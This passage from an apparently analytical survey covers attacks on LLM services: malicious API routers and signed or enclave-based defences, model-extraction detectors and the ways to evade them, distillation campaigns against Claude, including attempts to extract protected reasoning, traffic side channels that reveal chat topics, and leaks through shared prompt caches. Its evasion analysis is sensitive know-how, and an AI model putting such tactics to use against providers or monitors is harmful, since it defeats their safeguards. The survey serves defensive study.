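The main obstacle to signing tool calls is that providers have to take part. In April, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls, and in November Wu and colleagues still found no support for signing in the ordinary router services they tested.

A signature on the answer also doesn't hide the request. The 17 routers linked to stolen credentials could have passed along every answer unchanged, so signing would not have stopped the thefts. Luo and colleagues offer an optional layer that encrypts the body of each message and leaves only the routing information readable. Their scheme also signs outgoing requests, since a router could otherwise change the question and return a properly signed answer to the altered question. *AEX* (2026) describes a related design for requests that pass through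 several services, and notes that its signatures do not rule out a hidden prompt.

### Routers in sealed hardware

Another approach lets the router handle plain text but keeps its operator from seeing it. Some processors can run code in an enclave, an isolated area that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running in the enclave.

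Xie and colleagues used this to build a router called AEGIS. The enclave contains only the code that passes messages along, while accounts and billing stay outside. The user's software sends nothing until the attestation matches a version of the code that someone has inspected. In tests, all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues describe worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. AEGIS is easier to adopt than signing because the provider doesn't have to change anything. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request and 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte one, compared with about a second for a call to a model.

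An attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless, so somebody still has to read it. Xie and colleagues kept the part that needs reading to 851 lines. When they planted ten faults in it, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, which suggests that users could have an agent do much of the inspection. Ten faults is a small test, though, and a malicious operator would presumably hide faults better.

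*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes an attested router that gives the user a signed record of the route each request took, including any switch to a backup provider. The prototype has been run on 30 live requests, which shows that it works but not how it would perform under heavy use. It also covers only one router, so a chain of routers would need an attestation at every step.

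AEGIS still lets its operator see the size and timing of messages, the account and the provider. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed parts of a model's answers from traffic patterns like these, and note that a router operator is unusually well placed to try it. They suggest padding messages to a uniform size inside the enclave, but haven't built this yet.

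## Copying a model through its API, and detectors of unusual queries

Unlike the attacks described so far, which harm a system's users, model extraction harms the company that owns the model, and the attacker is one of its customers. AI companies keep their best models on their own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The attacker sends many requests, collects the answers and trains a second model to reproduce them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distillation becomes an attack when the model's owner has forbidden it.

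Knowing what users ask helps an attacker copy a model through its API in two ways. The attacker can train the copy on the kinds of request users make, since a copy works best on the kinds it was trained on, and can make their own requests look ordinary to a provider that may be watching for odd ones. Most research has focused on the detection of odd requests, and much of it assumes that the attacker doesn't know what ordinary requests look like.

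### PRADA's premise

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) presented a general detector for attempts to copy image classifiers. Attackers at the time typically began with a few real images and made many more by altering them in steps chosen to reveal as much as possible about the model. The researchers expected these queries to be distributed differently from a customer's.

PRADA measures the distance from each new image to the nearest earlier image that the same customer sent and the model put in the same class. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, so the researchers expected an ordinary customer's distances to do the same. Altering images by a fixed amount produces spikes in the distribution instead. Once it has 100 distances for a customer, PRADA runs a standard statistical test and raises an alarm if they fit a bell curve too poorly.

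On a model that recognises handwritten digits, the detector PRADA caught two attacks within 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a model that recognises traffic signs, the setting that gave no false alarms missed one of four attacks. A stricter setting caught all four but raised many false alarms on harmless queries from a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches.

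Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker copying a model could evade PRADA by using enough accounts, adding enough useless queries, or imitating the distribution of ordinary queries. They left the last of these to future work.

### A copier who looks like a customer

An attacker can also copy a model using existing photographs instead of generated images. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, sent 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, to five image classifiers and trained copies on the outputs. The copies reached between 75% and 97% of the originals' accuracy.

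They also built a detector that checks separately whether each image is the kind the model was made for. Because the detector keeps no record of who sent what, a copier gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts. For four of the five models, it caught 93 to 99% of the copier's images and accepted 93 to 99% of the ordinary ones. The fifth model sorted everyday objects into 256 categories, and 42% of its category labels also occur in ImageNet. For this model, the detector caught 63% of the copier's images and wrongly flagged 44% of the ordinary ones.

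Atli and colleagues argue that the problem affects every method that looks for out-of-place queries. Someone who knows what a model is for can collect suitable images from search engines or data vendors, and those images won't differ from a customer's. The researchers didn't run this attack, but the result for the fifth model suggests the same thing. Detection of this kind is even harder for a general chatbot, because very few requests to it are out of place.

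Queries like those customers send also produce a more accurate copy. When the researchers tried to copy the other four models using photographs of retinas, the copies' accuracy was between 4% and 42%. An attacker therefore has reason to imitate customers' queries even if nobody is checking for unusual ones.

### Changing the answers

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, drop the assumption that a copier's queries look unusual. Their defence doesn't try to identify copiers. The provider trains a replacement model d that agrees with the original model f on ordinary inputs but is hard to copy. During training, a simulated copier c learns from the replacement's answers to cropped, flipped and recoloured versions of the provider's own training images. The replacement is adjusted to minimise

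E[L(f(x), d(x))] − λ E[L(c(x′), d(x′))],

where L measures disagreement between two models, x is an ordinary image, x′ is an altered one, and λ sets how much weight the provider gives to stopping the copier. The simulated copier meanwhile keeps trying to agree with the replacement. The deployed system averages the answers of three replacements with different designs.

On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the defence cut a copy's accuracy from 87.4% to 40.7% when the service returned a probability for every category. When the service returned only the top category, the copy's accuracy fell much less, from 84.7% to 71.0%. Honest users did not lose accuracy, because the averaged model was slightly more accurate than the original (95.5% against 94.9%).

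The copiers in these tests generated all their queries artificially, so they sent the unusual queries that earlier defences were built to counter. For a copier with real images similar to the training data, Cheng and colleagues report improvements over rival defences of more than five percentage points in many cases. The evidence is therefore weakest for the copier with real images, who motivated the work.

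The experiments also cover only image classifiers. A chatbot returns text, which is probably closer to returning only the top category than to returning a full list of probabilities. Someone copying the model who sends the same queries as customers will get the same answers, so a defence of this type needs answers that are useful to customers but poor for training a copy.

### A detector for language-model traffic

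Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, go back to looking for unusual queries, but they judge a whole batch of traffic at once. Let P_b be the distribution of ordinary, or benign, queries and P_a the distribution of the copier's. If the copier sends a share r of the traffic, the queries in a batch come from the mixture

M_r = (1 − r) P_b + r P_a.

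An account used only for copying has r = 1. A small r means the copier is hidden among other users or sends ordinary requests as cover.

The detector turns every query in the batch into an embedding and compares the batch with stored benign queries using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It adds the average similarity between pairs within the batch to the average similarity between pairs within the stored set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between pairs with one query from each. If both sets come from the same distribution, the expected score is zero. The researchers need no examples of attacks to set the alarm threshold, because they compare benign batches with each other 1,000 times and take the score that 95% of the comparisons stay below.

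The tests covered 14 pairings of attack queries with benign ones, drawn from four published extraction methods. The attack queries were medical questions, reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, and text derived from Wikipedia. The benign queries were medical questions that people had asked ChatGPT and items from standard datasets, such as film reviews and news stories. Each batch contained 1,500 queries.

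| Copier's share of the batch (r) | Batches flagged by the MMD detector | Batches flagged by PRADA, adapted to text |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 66.3% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |

A version of PRADA closer to the original flagged 51.6% of benign users and 49.0% of copiers, which is no better than chance. Its bell-curve assumption evidently doesn't carry over from images to text.

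The MMD detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, even though its threshold is one that 5% of benign comparisons exceed. The rate is lower because the detector averages each batch's score over 20 samples of stored queries, which removes much of the random variation. With only one sample, the rate was 5.3%. Even 0.3% can be a burden, because a service with 100 million requests a day would fill about 67,000 batches and get about 200 false alarms daily.

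The detection rates may partly reflect how different the chosen datasets are, since film reviews and Wikipedia sentences are easy to tell apart. The medical pairing, the only one with real chatbot questions, was also among the easier cases, but a program had generated the attack questions in that pairing. An attacker who replayed real people's questions would presumably be harder to detect.

The detector also depends on having clean records. When attack queries made up 1% of the stored benign set, detection at r = 5% fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 10%, the detector flagged 93.9% of clean batches and none of the batches in which the copier's share was also 10%, because its baseline for normal traffic now included a copier's queries. A provider that has unknowingly served a copier for months may have no clean records, and old ones go out of date when normal traffic changes, as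 it does during the April rush of tax questions to Claude.

An experiment by Liu, Guo and Dong comes close to measuring how much knowledge of ordinary traffic helps someone copy a model. Choosing queries that looked more ordinary lowered detection at r = 5% from 84% to 70% at best, made no difference at r = 10% or above, and reduced the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. That loss seems to conflict with the finding from image models that suitable queries make better copies. The likely explanation is that the queries still came from Wikipedia text, while the model being copied judges film reviews. Someone with many real film reviews might be able to send ordinary-looking queries without losing accuracy, but the experiment didn't test that.

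### How the copier's share limits any detector

The fall in detection at low r follows from the mixture itself. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of queries. For any set A,

M_r(A) − P_b(A) = r [P_a(A) − P_b(A)].

The largest possible difference on the left is therefore r times the largest on the right:

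TV(M_r, P_b) = r · TV(P_a, P_b).

If a rule judges the traffic from a single query, its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most this distance. For example, suppose the copier's queries are very distinctive, with a total variation distance of 0.8 from benign ones, but make up only 5% of the traffic. The rule's detection rate can then exceed its false-alarm rate by at most four percentage points.

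Detectors can look at more queries, but they need a great many more. Take a simple test that gives each query a number, such as its length, and averages the numbers over n queries. Let benign queries have mean μ_b and standard deviation σ, and let the copier's have mean μ_a. The copier moves the expected average by r(μ_a − μ_b), while chance moves it by about σ/√n. The strength of the signal relative to the noise is

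z = r (μ_a − μ_b) √n / σ.

To keep z the same as r falls, n has to grow in proportion to 1/r². At r = 0.1 the test needs about 100 times as many queries as at r = 1, and at r = 0.05 about 400 times as many. (The figures are approximate because the spread of the mixture also changes with r.)

The MMD score follows roughly the same rule, because its expected value shrinks with r² and its random variation with 1/n. On five of the pairings, increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,500 queries raised the detection rate at r = 5% from 1.2% to 74.4%. If the rule holds, the detector would need batches of about 6,000 queries to catch a copier at r = 5% as reliably as it now catches one at r = 10%.

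Copiers that reuse a template can be easier to find than the rule suggests. If every one of a copier's queries contains a phrase that no customer uses, a single appearance of that phrase is enough to detect the copying. At r = 0.1, 29 queries give a 95% chance of at least one appearance, and the number needed grows with 1/r instead of 1/r².

At the other extreme, if P_a and P_b are the same, then M_r equals P_b for every r. Batches of any size have the same distribution with or without the copier, so any test of their content raises alarms equally often in both cases. This assumes that the copier's queries are independent draws from the benign distribution. If the copier sent the same thousand realistic questions over and over, a test could detect the repetition.

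A copier can therefore become harder to detect by lowering r or by bringing P_a closer to P_b. To lower r, the copier only needs to hide its requests among those of many other users, and it doesn't need to know what they are asking. Bringing P_a closer to P_b requires knowledge of ordinary traffic or a supply of requests from ordinary users.

### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying abilities from its model Claude, mainly reasoning, coding and tool use. The companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

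The companies used Claude through resellers because Anthropic doesn't sell access to it in China. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated requests from its other customers. Anthropic says this was meant to make detection harder.

The mixing lowered r, but it doesn't show that anyone had studied normal traffic, because the reseller's real customers supplied the cover by using the service. The distillation requests themselves remained distinctive, so P_a was still far from P_b, much as PRADA's premise would predict. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

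This is partly to be expected, since the count includes only campaigns that were caught. If another company had copied Claude with requests that looked like ordinary users' requests, the count might not include it.

The investigators also used a lot of evidence besides the wording of requests. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

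### Later disclosures

台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent a letter to two US senators in June, alleging that people linked to Alibaba used about 25,000 fake accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alibaba itself had not responded to the newspaper.

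In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) sided with the model developers in a joint advisory. They said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies, these six companies spread their requests over several providers and routes and switched automatically when one was blocked.

On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that operators had begun in early July to manipulate its models into revealing protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI tied part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence.

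The most interesting disclosure about user traffic is Anthropic's September report on seven Chinese laboratories, which ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises. One Alibaba operation accounted for 151 million exchanges. Some laboratories fed Claude users' conversations with the laboratories' own models, and some silently passed their customers' requests on to Claude. Others bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers.

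Requests like these come from real people, so P_a may be close to P_b without anyone imitating ordinary traffic. The match is unlikely to be perfect, since the users of a Chinese chatbot probably differ from Claude's in language and interests. The laboratories may have chosen such requests because they make good training material, with the disguise as a side effect. Either way, a detector tuned to repetitive prompts would find much less repetition to flag.

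Buying transcripts is even harder to detect at the API. The copier sends no requests to the provider, which sees only those of the reseller's customers, who may not know that anyone is selling their conversations. The operator of an API router is well placed to collect these transcripts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, likewise suggests that such purchases are not simple to stop, though direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop.

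### Identity, payment, coordination and volume

Some signals work even if the copier knows exactly what ordinary users ask, because copying a model takes many exchanges and someone has to open and pay for the accounts. The September advisory recommends watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and single customers with the throughput of a large business. However, a legitimate start-up could easily match all three descriptions on the day it launches a product.

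Volume is a weaker signal when a copier has many accounts. In the February campaigns, the average account made about 670 exchanges, less than half of one batch in the MMD experiments. The accounts in the Alibaba letter averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a programmer with a coding agent can exceed in a morning. A limit low enough to stop those accounts would also stop many honest users.

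Atli and colleagues considered making every customer pay in advance for more than 100,000 queries. This would make it very expensive to spread the copying over many accounts, since 24,000 accounts would have had to buy 2.4 billion queries to use 16 million. It would also shut out students, hobbyists and anyone else who needs a few hundred queries. The researchers say that identity checks and rate limits also make a service less useful to honest customers, and only slow down someone copying the model.

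Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because fraudsters used these types of account most often. Providers also try to attract these users with easier access, and genuine applicants now have to provide more proof.

Links between accounts are probably more useful than any one account's behaviour. If a provider can group accounts by payment method, timing or network address, it can test their combined traffic. The copier's share of that traffic, r, may be close to 100%. By the 1/r² rule, raising r from 0.1 to 1 cuts the number of queries needed by a factor of about 100. Three average accounts from the February campaigns would then supply more than enough queries for one batch. If a reseller mixes in its other customers' traffic, r can rise only to the copier's share of the reseller's total.

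The members of a university laboratory may also share a payment card and a network, and run the same script at the same hour. Providers and cloud companies now exchange technical indicators of distillation, so one company's mistake could lead several services to block a customer. Liu, Guo and Dong recommend that people review decisions before a provider acts on them, and that affected users have a clear way to appeal.

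The advisory also recommends that providers subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful as training data. An honest customer under suspicion would get worse answers without being told, which would make it hard to appeal. The copiers may well notice before the honest customer does, because the advisory says they run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures.

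OpenAI's latest defences apply to every user, so it doesn't have to decide who is a copier. In internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*, 2026). OpenAI also found that models trained on exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries of it (O’Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026). Hiding the reasoning therefore makes the answers less useful to a copier, whatever the copier asks and however many accounts it has.

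O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents. A model's reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and a company that can't read it may not step in until the agent has done something destructive.

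## How user queries become visible, and what secrecy protects

A laboratory that buys transcripts from a reseller gets everything the users typed. Most other ways of learning about a service's traffic reveal less. The full text gives an attacker wording to copy and held-out queries for testing an attack. An attacker who knows only the topic of each conversation can still see who is asking about what, and one who knows only each topic's share of overall traffic can see which topics are common enough to be worth attacking.

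| Route | What it reveals | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| API router | Full text, as users send it | The router's operator |
| Exposed or sold logs | Full text, often with account details | Whoever finds or buys them |
| Public chat datasets | Full text, usually from another service's users | Anyone |
| Shared prompt cache | Whether someone recently sent text with a guessed beginning | Other customers |
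| Encrypted network traffic | The likely topic of a conversation | Internet providers, governments, people on the same Wi-Fi |
| Published usage reports | Aggregate shares of topics or tasks | Anyone |

### Topics that show through encryption

Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. TLS hides the content of each piece but not its length, because the encrypted version is as long as the original plus a constant. Someone watching the connection can therefore record the pieces' sizes and arrival times without decrypting anything. This kind of indirect leak is called a side channel.

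McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested in *Whisper Leak* whether these patterns reveal the topic of a user's question. They chose one sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal, and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted answers. They then trained three kinds of classifier to distinguish the money laundering questions from the unrelated ones, and tested them on 20 versions of the question left out of training.

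The researchers scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%, and packet sizes alone were usually enough. Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84% and Amazon's Nova models between 71% and 78%, possibly because some services send many tokens at once.

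Each detector is built for one topic and shows an observer only whether a conversation resembles it. Other researchers have tried to recover more. *Whisper Leak* cites work from 2024 that reconstructed parts of answers from the lengths of their tokens, and *NetEcho* (2025) aims to recover whole conversations.

### What 100% precision means for a rare topic

Almost half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, but an internet provider might see one such conversation in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to that ratio. For 17 models, they report 100% precision at 20% recall, so the detector would find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight models, precision was still 100% at 50% recall.

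These figures rest on a small number of test questions. If r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations that the detector flags by mistake, then

precision = r / (r + 10,000 f).

When the test produces no false alarms, f is zero and the formula gives a precision of 100%, however few questions the test included. Four other models have a projected precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which matches one false alarm among roughly 2,340 unrelated questions. The test set was probably that size, since 2,340 is about a fifth of the 11,716. Zero false alarms in 2,340 questions is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.13%. At that rate, a detector with 20% recall would have a precision of about 1.5%.

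The experiment shows that the topic leaks, but it can't show whether an observer could pick out one conversation in 10,000. The researchers call for a conservative reading and say that real traffic may differ from their sample. Questions about money laundering are also easier to distinguish from Quora questions about rainbows and job screening than they would be from questions about tax or banking law. But accuracy kept improving with more training data, and an observer could also benefit from long conversations or several conversations from one user, which the researchers did not test.

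Rare topics matter most for surveillance, for instance by a government looking for dissidents. An attacker choosing what to plant in a document collection is more interested in common ones, and for those the same detector would do much better. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.13%, a detector with 50% recall would be about 95% precise on a topic that makes up 5% of traffic. An observer could also estimate the topic's share without knowing which flags were correct. If F is the share of all conversations that the detector flags, the topic's share is

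p = (F − f) / (r − f).

If 2.6% of conversations were flagged, these rates would imply a share of about 5%. Nobody in the study tried this, and the observer would first have to measure r and f on traffic like the target's.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that sorted requests into six categories, such as summarising, coding and mathematical reasoning, using only encrypted traffic. It chose the right category 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. It was 97.7% accurate at identifying which of ten models had answered. Identifying the model may be more useful to someone planning a prompt injection, because attacks tuned to one model often fail on another. The test was easier than classifying traffic on a real network because the researchers ran small models on their own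 server, used only ten prompts per category, and gave the classifier a list of the possible categories and models in advance.

### Padding, batching and decoy packets

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never answered. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone had used the technique outside the laboratory.

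OpenAI's and Microsoft's fix adds random text of varying length, which the user's software discards, to each piece of the answer. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this padding only lowered the score of one of the three classifiers from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same work, still says the padding leaves no practical risk. That claim is more plausible at the 10,000-to-1 ratio, where two of the models that scored between 91% and 94% in the main tests had a projected precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall. But that projection also appears to depend on a single false alarm, so it is weak evidence that the padding solves the problem.

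Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini it lowered the attack's score only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake packets lowered the attack's score on the same model by 4.8 points and doubled or tripled traffic. The surest protection is to send packets of one size at a constant rate, but this delays answers and wastes capacity.

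Running a model on one's own computer keeps queries and answers off the network, but they can still leak to other programs on the same machine. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) recovered the gist of a local model's answers by using an ordinary program to monitor the processor's memory cache.

### Prompt caches that customers share

A prompt cache stores the model's intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt. If a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses those calculations and the answer starts sooner. Unlike the semantic caches described earlier, a prompt cache doesn't reuse answers. But if customers share a cache, one customer can infer from a fast response that another recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

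*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers sent long strings of random letters from one account, then sent strings with the same beginning from another account and compared the response times with those for new strings. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all customers. After the researchers reported this, at least five providers made changes, such as separating the caches of different organisations.

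Routers can undo that separation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that customers who used the providers directly couldn't detect each other's prompts. Customers who went through OpenRouter could, because the router sent everyone's requests under its own account and the providers treated its customers as one organisation. On Groq, every test request from a second customer hit the first customer's cache, compared with 4.8% on OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys. Fahey tested one model per provider and used random text, so the results don't show how often real prompts would match.

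A cache is a poor way to learn what users ask in general. The attacker has to guess a text before testing it, and the guess must match the cached text from the first word. Many deployed systems put the operator's standing instructions at the start of the prompt, so a test of a user's question would fail unless the attacker also had those instructions exactly right. The instructions are more exposed because they're the same in every request. They can reveal what a system is for, though an attacker can often learn that just by using it.

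### Chats that people publish

Some user conversations are published deliberately. WildChat contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, mostly from a website where visitors could try and compare chatbots. Both datasets give researchers and anyone else the exact wording of real requests.

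The people in these datasets chose to use a free research service, and many were probably testing what a chatbot could do. Their requests are a reasonable guide to how people talk to a general assistant, but a poor guide to how they use a hospital's booking system or an engineering firm's internal search. The conversations are also becoming outdated, because they date from 2023 and 2024, when few people used agents. Comparisons with later deployment data have already shown the mismatch that Li describes.

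Usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, are recent and cover the provider's real users, but they give the shares of broad topics instead of actual requests. Someone could take the topic shares from a report and the wording from a dataset. The result would imitate ChatGPT's traffic fairly well, but would be a poor match for the traffic of any specialised system built on the same model.

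### Logs that escape or change owners

Deployed systems also keep records of their use, called telemetry, which can become public by accident. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. Its logs contained users' chats and secret keys. That summer, thousands of ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results because users had ticked an option that made shared chats discoverable. OpenAI then removed the option.

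Companies can also transfer logs legally. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In November it agreed to sell its app, brand, models and users' chats to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC for $10 million, subject to an auction. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without new consent from anyone. The privacy promises Character.AI made in the contract would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made none for afterwards.

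Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms of this sale, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) describes their objections. The records covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and linked each chat to a profile and an IP address. Some chats were about self-harm or eating disorders, and some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists. The buyer would not have had to honour deletion requests and could have resold the data. Character.AI had told users in its policy that it did not sell personal information for money.

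Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge let the bid go ahead on condition that the company name the bidder's backer, which turned out to be the investment firm Octave Advisors. Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company disputes that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says the buyer will keep the service running and the chats will move so that users don't lose their characters and histories. The terms now exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

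A companion service would be worth much less to its users without their chat histories, and nothing suggests that the buyer plans to attack anyone. But users shared their secrets under one company's promises, and another company may soon hold them under different ones. The main security risk is resale or a later breach. The chats would then give an attacker both the wording of requests and the habits of particular people, who can't take back what they wrote.

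### Can a query distribution serve as a key?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military ciphers. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. He also required that correspondents be able to change the key whenever they like, so an army whose code book is captured can issue a new key the same day.

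An operator that relies on attackers not knowing what users ask is using the query distribution as a secret key, and it makes a poor one. The operator can't replace it after a leak, because users would have to start asking for different things. The distribution does drift, but the operator doesn't control when, and the change is often slight. Every user already knows part of it, and because it isn't random, attackers can guess more. A modern key may be one of 2¹²⁸ equally likely values, whereas the purpose of a student help desk reveals much of what students ask it, and a few invented requests are often enough for an attack on a known topic.

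An approximate key is also useless, since a cipher key with one wrong digit decrypts nothing. An approximate picture of traffic can be almost as good as an exact one. Suppose an attacker has an estimate p̂ of the real distribution p and picks attack b, which does best under p̂, when attack a would have done best under p. The attacker's loss is

Σ p(q) [s_a(q) − s_b(q)].

Because b is at least as good as a under the estimate, the same sum with p̂ in place of p is zero or negative. Subtracting it can't make the loss smaller, so the loss is at most

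Σ [p(q) − p̂(q)] [s_a(q) − s_b(q)] ≤ Σ |p(q) − p̂(q)|,

where the last step holds because success rates lie between 0 and 1. If the estimate assigns 5% of the traffic to the wrong topics, the sum on the right is 0.10, and the attacker loses at most ten percentage points of success. The loss is often zero, because the same attack comes out best under both distributions. An attacker who thinks that a topic makes up 35% of requests when it really makes up 40% will probably still choose it.

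Kerckhoffs's advice would be to put the secret in a key instead, which the operator can choose at random and change after a leak. The secret string that Zhang, Liu and colleagues added to cached questions is such a key, though it gave only modest protection. The private key that a provider could use to sign its answers is another.

### What secrecy is still good for

Query logs can be worth keeping secret even when the queries are easy to guess, because guessing doesn't tell an attacker which topics are common. An attacker without the logs has to plant more documents, accept more failures or spend time probing, and each of these makes discovery more likely. No study has measured how much harder this makes an attack on a private deployment. The difference is probably small for a public chatbot and larger for an internal system with a specialised vocabulary.

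Privacy is a stronger reason to keep user traffic secret than preventing attacks is. The Character.AI chats would deserve protection even if they didn't help attackers plant documents or hijack agents. Privacy requires hiding what each person wrote, but an operator can still publish that 10% of requests concern health. Hiding the traffic from attackers would mean withholding that figure too.

One argument against secrecy is that outsiders can't test a system on realistic requests if they have no idea what the requests are. Another is that a company that withholds all its telemetry leaves the public to take its word about how people use its product. Defenders of openness can point to two outside tests that led providers to make changes: Gu and colleagues' cache audit, after which at least five did so, and Whisper Leak, after which four did. These cases support letting outsiders test live services,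 but they are weaker evidence for publishing chats, because neither used real ones. The cache audit used random letters, and Whisper Leak used questions from Quora. Real chats would have made Whisper Leak more convincing, particularly its estimate of false alarms, and some were already available in WildChat.

Publishing aggregate shares seems a reasonable compromise for large general services, because attackers can guess many of the main topics anyway, and testers without the shares may spend their effort on requests nobody makes. The case is weaker for a small internal system, because few outsiders have a legitimate reason to test it and an unusual topic may point to one person or one confidential project.

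### What four protections deny an attacker

An operator can limit leaks by restricting access to the logs, deleting them quickly, publishing only aggregates or adding the mathematical guarantee known as differential privacy.

**Access limits** keep outsiders and most employees from reading the query text. Of the four measures, only access limits can also hide what share of queries each topic makes up. They don't protect against a router or a network observer, since neither needs the operator's logs. They also depend on whoever controls the company, which can change suddenly if the company is sold.

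**Short retention** limits how much a breach or sale exposes. If Character.AI had deleted chats after 30 days, far fewer would have been in dispute, though its users would also have lost histories they valued. Deletion does much less to hide the overall distribution of requests. If a service receives 100,000 independent requests a day and keeps them for one day, its logs are still enough to estimate the share of a 1% topic to within about 0.06 percentage points. Someone who stole a single day's logs would miss each person's history, rare requests and changes over the year.

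**Aggregation** removes the wording of users' queries. Anthropic's analysis tool Clio automatically groups similar conversations and leaves out groups with too few users. An attacker who reads its report learns which topics are popular but gets no real requests to copy or to test an attack on. Comparing aggregates can still reveal information about individuals. If a company's weekly count of questions about parental leave rises from 20 to 21 in the week that one new employee starts, colleagues may infer that the new employee asked.

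**Differential privacy** addresses that problem by adding random noise. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only in one person's data. A publishing procedure M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set O of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O).

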